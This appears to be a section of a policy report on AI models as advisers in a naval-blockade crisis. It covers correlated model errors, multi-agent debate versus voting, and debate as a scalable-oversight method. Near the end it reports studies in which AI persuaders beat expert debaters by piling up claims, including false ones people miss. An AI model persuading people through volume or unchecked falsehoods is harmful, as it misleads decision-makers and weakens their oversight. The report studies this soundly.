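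When the model supplied only its own counterarguments, juniors became more satisfied and felt less marginalised. One said that the AI's dissent meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." But they did not send more messages or feel safer about disagreeing. Across the whole experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether any decisions improved. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported higher satisfaction without a significant gain in psychological safety in 12 groups. Its scores match half of the 2026 data, so the two papers probably report the same experiment.

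The private channel backfired. Juniors who used it typed more, averaging about 709 characters against 578 without AI, though this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Their rating of psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. They had seen their opinions ignored by the seniors, one of whom said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In the hiring experiment too, the amount each person wrote was about as unequal with the model as without it. However, groups that shared a facilitator brought out more of the facts that only one member held (2.3 about the right candidate, against 1.7).

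### Can a model be an authentic dissenter?

A government can test whether a language model reaches a view without being told to, even though it is disputed whether the model holds views as a person does. Staff could give it the evidence on the blockade without assigning it a side, and ask it twenty times, in varied wording, what the navy would do. If it predicted in fourteen of those runs that the navy would fire, its disagreement with the analysts would be worth reporting as some evidence about the navy, or at least about how the model interprets such situations.

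Such a model would still lack much of what made Ball formidable. He had a reputation to lose, and he kept making his case for nearly two years. Seniors in the Korean experiment complained that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it seem contrarian. Developers can instruct a model to hold its position, but its persistence would then also be assigned rather than the result of real disagreement.

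Listeners might discount dissent even from a model with a view of its own, because the discount seems to depend mostly on what they believe about the source. In Korea, seniors ignored a junior's sincere opinions when the private channel delivered them under an AI label. Nemeth's devil's advocate was openly sincere but also lost influence because the role was assigned. Neither result is conclusive for models. Lee and colleagues did not show seniors the same messages under a human name, and the junior's arguments may have been weak or arrived too late. A better test would present the same objection to different groups as a colleague's opinion, a colleague's assigned role, a model's assigned role or a model's unprompted conclusion.

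Chiang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups relied too heavily on an AI's recommendations, more so than individuals did. Perhaps people defer to a model when it gives them an answer but dismiss it when it gives them more work. If so, a leader who trusts a chatbot's advice might still ignore its objections, and adding a devil's advocate would do little to reduce dependence on a single source.

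For now, a model is better suited to finding objections than to arguing for them. It can point to a harbour chart or an overlooked intercept, which the principals can check regardless of who raised it. It can also collect each official's view before the meeting and show the custodian-manager where they differ. If the naval attaché thinks the other side will fire, the custodian-manager should ask the attaché to say so at the meeting.

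## Do competing models give independent advice?

A government that doesn't want to depend on one AI model can put the same question to several, usually from different developers. This report calls this practice model pluralism. In the blockade decision, the staff might ask three companies' models how likely the hostile navy is to fire on an escorted convoy, and give the leader the average. Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Research so far suggests that they make many of the same ones, although the most alarming figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

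### Why averaging needs disagreement

Suppose the three models forecast a 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance that the navy will fire, and it does. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The three models score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which averages 0.31. Their average forecast, 50 per cent, scores 0.25, which is better than the expected score from picking one model at random. If all three models had forecast 50 per cent, averaging would not have improved the score.

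The gain always equals the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from the group's mean (here 0.06). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to research on neural networks in the 1990s. An average forecast is therefore at least as accurate as its typical member, but it may be less accurate than the best one. Here the model that said 80 per cent did far better than the average, though the leader could not have known beforehand that it would.

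### How many advisers is it really?

The effective number of advisers is how many fully independent advisers would give an average as reliable as that of the actual, correlated ones. To derive it, suppose there are k equally accurate advisers. Over many questions, each adviser's errors average zero and have a variance (average squared error) of s². The errors of any two advisers have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The variance of the average of all k is then

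(1/k²) × [k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²] = s² × [1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k

The first term in the square brackets adds up each adviser's own error, and the second adds the overlap between every pair. The average of n fully independent advisers would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of advisers = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

| Correlation r | 3 advisers count as | 10 advisers count as | Limit for any number |
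|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Averaging the advice of several models is equivalent to consulting at most 1/r independent advisers, where r is the correlation between the models' errors, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that the models don't share. At a correlation of 0.77, consulting a hundred models is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent advisers.

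The formula can also make a group of models look better than it is. If every model overestimates the risk of war by ten points, their average will also be ten points too high, but r will not reveal this because adding a constant to the errors does not change their correlation.

Language models share this problem with epidemic models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that research teams submitted to a US government hub for COVID-19 forecasts and found groups whose errors often correlated above 0.95. The long list of contributors therefore amounted to a few distinct families of models.

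### Wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032. Models picking wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time on the first leaderboard and about 13 per cent of the time on the second, where most questions have ten options. The models actually matched 60 per cent of the time on the first and 42 per cent on the second.

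More accurate models agreed with each other more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether they came from the same company. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. On the second, a shared company or basic design mattered more than accuracy. Governments will want to buy the best models, but those models may give them less independent advice.

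Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a well-written question has a tempting wrong answer that people choose too. Kim and colleagues show that models' errors are far from independent, but they don't show that three models are more alike than three analysts who went to the same university.

A July 2026 audit of newer models supports the same conclusion, though with much less data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Ding estimated that the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters would produce matches only 27 to 38 per cent of the time. The first two results are clearly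 above that range, but the third could be due to chance. A few of the questions may also have faulty answer keys, in which case two models that agree on a "wrong" answer may both be right.

Ding also tested how far to trust a model that keeps giving the same answer. Students put each science question to GPT-4.1 fifty times. When at least 80 per cent of the replies agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. Staff can usefully ask one model about the hostile navy twenty times to learn how consistent its answers are, but consistent answers may still be wrong.

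### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5 per cent correct. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than four of the models scored individually. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

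The majority vote did much better than a typical model, as individual scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent and averaged about 75. It fell short of Gemini partly because the weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest models', which would have lowered the result even if their errors had been unrelated. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help because the models fail together.

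Still, shared errors accounted for much of the majority's inaccuracy. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98 per cent of questions. Some of the errors were shared because the models lacked the same information. They could not search the web, and several of the hardest questions depended on a document that nobody had given them or a court ruling issued after their training. A ministry could fix that kind of error by supplying the missing document, but adding a sixteenth model without it would not help.

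### Is 0.77 a fair measure?

The figure of 0.77 comes from forecasting, which is closer to a leader's problem than a law exam is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability after reading only the question and some background. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability and correlated the models' errors. The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the mean hardly changed when Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were confidently right.

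Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3, though the formula gives 1.2. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

The trouble is that each error subtracts the same outcome. Imagine two strangers who guess the chance that a fair coin will land heads. They know nothing about the coin or each other, and their guesses scatter independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. When the coin lands heads, both have errors of about −0.5, and when it lands tails, both have errors of about +0.5. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each guess adds only 0.15², or 0.0225, of its own. The correlation is therefore

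r = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.92

By Spiro's measure, two people guessing independently look more alike than models from OpenAI and Google.

The effective number is still arithmetically correct. Averaging any number of guesses about a coin toss barely improves the score, because almost all the error is luck. But the models' errors can be highly correlated either because nobody could have predicted the events or because the models misjudge the same things, and only the second is a reason to prefer other advisers.

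Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation is due to luck. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Because the users faced the same luck, it can explain at most about 0.084 of the models' error. Subtracting this from the shared error leaves a correlation of about 0.5, at which three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent advisers. This suggests that much of the correlation is not due to luck, but the estimate assumes that the models had no information the users lacked. It also can't separate shared misjudgement from shared ignorance, since the users could read the news and the models could not.

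A proper test would give the same questions and background to individual people who forecast about as accurately as the models, and calculate their correlations in the same way. If pairs of people also correlated at about 0.77, three models would be no more alike than three people. If they correlated at about 0.4, a leader who replaced three analysts with three models would lose a good deal of independence. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't answer this question, because Spiro took it from earlier research instead of measuring it on these questions.

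### Do newer models differ more?

Developers have since replaced all three of Spiro's models, and most of the models in Kim and colleagues' data are even older. The closest study to a repeat with newer models is by Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company. They compared forecasts from five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained for forecasting) on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Their measure avoids the coin-toss problem because it compares the forecasts with each other rather than with the outcomes.

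GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made similar forecasts, while those of Grok and the specially trained model differed more from the rest. Aitchison and colleagues tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models could largely make up for the loss.

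These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error. They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, which inflates its score. The pattern is still believable, and it is more encouraging than Spiro's because at least one major company's model differed noticeably from the others.

Correlations in other kinds of work vary widely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, which would make 30 of them equivalent to 1.65 independent advisers. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and measured how far they got the same ones right, finding correlations of 0.38 to 0.65. When models judged other models' answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*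 (2026), the average error correlation in one group was 0.24, which makes three judges equivalent to about two independent ones. The studies measure correlation differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. None of the studies concerns a crisis, and a government should not assume that their figures apply to its own questions.

### Models that lean differently

Other research seems to point the opposite way, because models often disagree about what a government should do. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the foreign-policy test that produced the escalation figures reported earlier, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI built. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped countries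 into them to make 66,473 questions. For each question, the model chooses from two or three courses of action. The paper covers seven models from 2024, although CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* gives the number as eight.

The models differed significantly on only one of the four subjects, escalation. When a middle option was available, the smaller of Meta's two Llama models chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one, so models from the same company can differ in how readily they escalate. The number of options also affected the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed inclined to escalate when it had only two options, but mostly chose threats when it had three.

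The models were more alike on the other subjects. All of them recommended cooperation to each of the five main countries more than 75 per cent of the time. The models also tended to give Western governments more aggressive advice, so three of them could agree on an aggressive American response partly because of the country's name. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this tendency to the training data.

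Wargames show a similar mixture. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. GPT-3.5 more often chose to fire on the Chinese vessels, while GPT-4 more often chose defensive positions and intelligence gathering. Both models came from OpenAI and are now obsolete.

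*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options that American graduate students had received in four crisis simulations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' choices agreed at 0.41. Adding the students' choices lowered this only to 0.39, so in these exercises the models were hardly more like each other than like the students, and they diverged more in the second round. But the study covered only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and the human players were students rather than experienced officials.

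#### Why a different leaning is not an independent error

Suppose a hawkish model estimates a 60 per cent chance that an adversary will fire in one crisis and a 40 per cent chance in another, while a dovish model estimates 30 and 10 per cent. Both models rank the first crisis as more dangerous, although the 30-point gap between them each time would make officials think they were getting two views. If the adversary fires only in the second crisis, both models have ranked the crises wrongly, and averaging their estimates to 45 and 25 per cent preserves the mistake. A constant gap between the models does not lower r, the correlation between their errors.

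Averaging the answers of models that lean in opposite directions can still improve accuracy if the truth lies between them, because their errors then offset each other. The benchmark can't show whether the truth lies there. As Jensen and colleagues stress, its scenarios have no correct answers, so it can measure the models' preferences but not their errors.

A recommendation also combines an estimate with an attitude to risk. Two models could both estimate that the blockading navy is bluffing and still give different advice on whether to send an escort. That difference is useful for multiple advocacy, which failed to produce a range of options when Jimmy Carter's advisers mostly agreed. A hawkish and a dovish model could each write the best case for its option. But both cases might rest on the same misjudgement of the admiral, and the leader would be less likely to notice it because the two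 cases differed on everything else.

A model's leanings are also easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a simulated crisis with one small model and scored its actions for escalation. Asking it to write privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 per cent. A staff could therefore get both hawkish and dovish advice from one model by changing a few dozen words, without adding any knowledge of the enemy.

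### Which remedies lower the correlation?

Buying models from different companies does not reliably produce independent advice. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but company explained only part of the pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no consistent benefit from mixing model families, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* could not distinguish models of the same family from any others. Training the same model twice also adds little independence. Two versions of one judge, trained identically except for the random starting point, had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second version raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

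#### Different documents

Giving each model different evidence is more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that forecasting agents with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents that all read the same material.

Giving the models different documents helps only with errors that come from the evidence, as with DiNapoli's specialised agents. Suppose half of each model's squared error comes from gaps in its documents and half from a way of interpreting them that all the models share. Completely separate documents would then reduce r, the correlation between the models' errors, to 0.5, and any number of models would be worth at most two independent advisers. Each model would also have less information, and someone would have to combine their findings. On the night before the Hamas attack,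 Israeli officers held separate warning signs that nobody combined.

#### Different roles

Having one model propose and another check is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't ensure that the checker will catch the proposer's mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the model whose work it supplemented. The arrangement whose errors least resembled those of the single judge it replaced improved accuracy by 10 points, while the most similar one improved it by 3. The difference came from pairing a model that was slow to reach a verdict with one that was quick, in either order. With only six arrangements, this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that staff should check how two models behave before assigning them roles.

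#### Choosing models that err differently

The most direct remedy is to measure the models' errors and choose a combination with low correlation, which can mean accepting a weaker model. Suppose a ministry averages the outputs of two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77. The squared error is about 12 per cent lower than with one model alone. If the second model has 50 per cent more squared error than the first but the correlation is only 0.2, the reduction is about 25 per cent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that choosing the most accurate models would be best if their errors were independent, which they are not. In one of its examples, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answers correctly, while a group averaging 81 per cent, mostly GPT models, does not.

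A bloc of similar models can also decide a simple majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that in one data set, most judges were wrong on 319 questions, and removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority correct on 150 of them. The researchers already knew which questions the majority had got wrong, but the result shows why a custodian-manager should not simply count how many models support a view.

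To choose models this way, a ministry would need a record of their forecasts on questions like its own, such as whether a ceasefire will last a month. It should also record individual analysts' forecasts on the same questions, to provide the human comparison that Spiro's study lacks. It would need many questions, all recent enough that the outcomes were not in the models' training data. Even then, models whose errors differ on ceasefire questions might all be wrong about a blockade.

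The ministry could also make its models less independent by tailoring them all in the same way. CSIS advises agencies to test models for bias and tailor them to the agencies' strategic needs. That is sensible for a single model that recommends force too readily. But if a government trains every model it buys on the same doctrine and corrects them all towards the same answers, it will probably make their errors more alike. It would do better to keep at least one model outside that process.

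Having the models debate each other, or adding a human forecast, might also help, though each has its own difficulties. Whatever a ministry chooses, it will have to repeat its measurements whenever a developer replaces a model, which now happens every few months. It should treat agreement among three models as little more than one opinion until it has measurements for the models it uses.

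## Does making models argue with each other improve advice?

A vote or an average uses only the models' answers. If the models also read and criticize each other's reasoning, one of them might catch a mistake that another made. Researchers use "debate" for three different methods. Several models can exchange answers until they converge, two models can argue opposite sides before a judge, or one model can criticize a plan that another has written. Exchanging answers has rarely beaten a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation. Debate before a judge and criticism of a plan have done better, mostly where someone could check the claims.

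### Exchanging answers until the models converge

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in 2023. To use it in the blockade decision, staff would ask three models separately whether the hostile navy will fire. Each model would then read the others' answers and reasons, and keep or change its own. After two or three rounds, staff would take the majority answer. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), Du's team reported significant gains over a single model for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

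Those gains depended on a weak comparison. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine standard tests. On one general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 per cent when it answered directly and 74.7 per cent with Du's method. But a single copy reasoning step by step scored 80.7 per cent, and a majority vote over several such answers scored 82.1. No debate method significantly beat step-by-step reasoning in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test.

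A fair test also has to hold the amount of computation equal, because three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers. Ferreira and colleagues did this with 23 small, openly available models. They compared debates among three copies of a model with a vote over nine answers that the same model gave independently. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
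|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer on all three tests, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it did significantly worse than the vote on the common-sense questions. It also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as much text, because each model had to reread the others' arguments.

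Not every result agrees. *MADIAVE* (2025) compared debate with voting at identifying a product's attributes, allowing each method ten calls to GPT-4o. Debate scored 87.9 per cent and voting 86.7. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that for knowledge questions, making the models reach a consensus worked slightly better than voting, but for reasoning questions, voting worked much better. So the type of question matters, but these results don't suggest that governments are missing a large advantage from debate.

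#### Why discussion may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation that treats each model as having some degree of belief in every possible answer. The model picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to those beliefs. It then reads the other models' answers and shifts its belief towards each answer according to how many of them gave it.

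An urn of coloured balls behaves in the same way. Suppose it holds three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. There is a 60 per cent chance that the share of red rises to four in six, and a 40 per cent chance that it falls to three in six. The expected share of red after the draw is therefore

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

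which is where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A particular discussion may lead the models to the right answer or away from it, but on average these effects cancel out. A vote taken after the discussion can even be worse than one taken before it, because the models have copied from each other and their errors have become more correlated. When Choi and colleagues had five copies of one small model answer seven sets of questions, a vote without discussion was right 76.9 per cent of the time on average. After five rounds of discussion, the figure was 70.5 per cent, although most of the drop came from arithmetic.

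The argument assumes that models count answers and do not weigh reasons. If models could recognise better arguments, they would switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones, and discussion would raise accuracy. The evidence on this is mixed. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that small models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. Ferreira and colleagues, however, found that models corrected errors more often than they introduced them, so discussion improved answers somewhat, though asking for more independent answers improved them about as much.

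Choi and colleagues also prevented any model that had reached the right answer from abandoning it, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71 to 83 per cent. This method requires an answer key, so they then tried one that doesn't, steering the models towards the majority's answer. That recovered most of the lost accuracy but was still slightly less accurate than a vote without discussion.

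#### When the models differ

Mixing models can make discussion more useful, as one would expect if copies of the same model add little to each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues ran debates in which either GPT-4o-mini or a Llama model, chosen at random, took each turn. With this mixture, Du's method averaged 76.7 per cent across the nine tests, compared with 74.3 with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9 with Llama alone. With a more elaborate method, though, the mixture did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

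Zhang and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a vote over both models' answers. Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison for 80 teams of three different models, and debate scored about one percentage point lower than the vote. The mixed teams overturned 64 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 43 per cent. So diversity helped, but teams benefited from it at least as much by voting as by debating.

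Giving copies of one model different characters is a poor substitute for using different models. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, three nearly identical characters lowered accuracy in school mathematics by 4.3 points, and more varied characters lowered it by only slightly less. The characters were deliberately extreme, including a Zen master who spoke in riddles, so more sensible roles may do better. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, debate scored slightly higher than a vote.

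Most of these studies used small models because the strongest ones answer nearly all the test questions correctly, which leaves little for debate to improve. The results may not hold for strong models on questions that those models also get wrong, such as what an admiral will do. If staff let models confer, they should probably stop after one exchange, since Ferreira and colleagues found almost no benefit from later rounds. They should also keep each model's original answer, so that the custodian-manager can see which models changed their answers and whether there was a reason.

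### Arguing opposite sides before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to assess directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The judge does not have to master the subject. If one model claims that the blockading captains need permission from their capital to fire, and the other cites an intercepted message delegating that permission, the judge can read that message instead of the whole file. The proposal relies on a hypothesis that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes: lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides argue as well as possible.

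In the original test, the judge was a simple program that identified images from a few pixels. When two AI systems competed to convince it by revealing six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Later experiments asked judges about a short story that the debaters had read. In the earliest ones, judges could look at the story only briefly, and one or two turns of argument between people did not significantly help them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results with longer debates in which the judge could not read the story but could ask questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes evidence that judges agree more readily with a lone adviser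 as it becomes more capable, and end up less accurate. This suggests that a leader who consults only one very good chatbot could be misled.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat advice from a single adviser on every task when that adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. But when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiments therefore seems to have come from giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see.

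#### Stronger debaters and human judges

People have since judged debates on subjects they held mistaken beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while one-sided advice left it slightly lower, at 60.0 per cent. One-sided advice did the most harm to the accuracy of people who began with mainstream scientific views, which fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

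Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological questions. Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and one-sided advice again had no significant effect.

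This is good evidence that hearing two sides is safer than hearing one, but the judges were still not very reliable. Each had to choose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. They began below that level partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of a very capable model, they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A weighted vote of several human judges did better, at 65.3 per cent correct. That suggests the principals should each reach a verdict on a debate before they discuss it.

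Replacing the human judge with a model is riskier. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. A government that automated the judging to save ministers' time could lose the benefit of debate, and would again be relying on a model's judgement.

### Attacking a plan

Red teams get their name from an early nineteenth-century Prussian wargame in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units to help prevent another such failure. Unlike a debater, an AI red team can criticise a plan or play the adversary without having to defend an alternative.

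*IFPV* (2026) tests military plans drafted by language models against an AI opponent, in a simulation that tracks movement, weapon range, hit probability and damage. This can expose a plan that reads well but sends ships into missile range. However, the score depends on that opponent and the simulator's rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that evaluations of military models rely mainly on tactical success, and that pursuing enemy casualties or captured territory can repeat old mistakes about attrition. A plan in which a convoy sinks three warships and reaches port might score well even if the government mainly wanted to avoid a war.

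A simulator score also doesn't show whether leaders decide better after reading a red team's report. To find out, researchers would have to give the report to some officials and withhold it from others considering the same plan.

#### When a critique helps

The clearest evidence on criticism itself comes from tests on computer programs and visual puzzles, where researchers can check every answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so the fact that it objected was informative, as it would not be from a devil's advocate who must always object.

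Adding a critic improved the judge's performance over hearing only the proposer in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving the criticism, which it took as evidence instead of verifying.

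Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense for people too. An official can't check a warning that a plan "faces serious logistical risks," but anyone with a map could have checked an objection to the escape route at the Bay of Pigs.

Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the proposer and the critic reply to each other added no measurable benefit. One good critique provided most of the benefit. So a ministry could get a single critique of each plan and use the time saved to check the objections. Before doing so, it should plant errors in old plans and test whether the model finds them more reliably than its staff do.

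### What happens without an answer key?

In all the experiments that measured accuracy, researchers knew the right answer and could count how often the judge chose it. A leader deciding on a blockade has no known right answer to check advice against, and this limits more than the ability to measure accuracy.

A leader who hasn't read the intercepts does resemble a judge who hasn't read the story, and debate helped most in that situation. But an intelligence file may not contain the answer, as the story always did. If nobody has intercepted the blockading captains' orders, two models arguing from the file could produce a lively debate without reaching the evidence that matters. Secrecy can also make the debate unfair. If only one model has access to an intercept, the other can't point out that it is ambiguous.

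Judged debates usually give two sides equal space, and experimenters make sure one is right. In a crisis, nine-tenths of the evidence may favour one side, and a leader who hears two equally fluent cases could easily conclude that the odds are close to even. A critic that can agree with an assessment, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, avoids some of this false balance. Both sides may also be wrong. If one model argues that a blockading navy will fire and the other argues that it will back down, the navy might instead ram the first ship.

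Other disagreements have no correct answer. The foreign minister may think an ally's port is worth risking sailors' lives for, while the treasury minister does not. Models can set out the drawbacks of each choice, but if the leader picks whichever model argues better, he or she will have decided a question of values on eloquence. It would be wiser to use judged debates for narrower questions of fact, such as whether the convoy has enough fuel to take the longer route, and leave the choice between goals to the principals.

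### The better arguer or the better argument?

If a leader can't tell which side is right, the side that argues better may win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that risk could be. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to persuade members of the public on political issues or to raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and been given paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

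The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their typical reply was 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and they answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims it made in a conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People mostly failed to notice which claims were false.

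Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a leader in a crisis has to decide within days, before much of the effect could fade. Expertise may not offer much protection either, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

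In these studies, each person heard from one persuader, and nobody was there to contest a false claim, so the results do not show that debate before a judge fails. In the story experiments, making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, probably because both sides improved and the honest side could cite the text.

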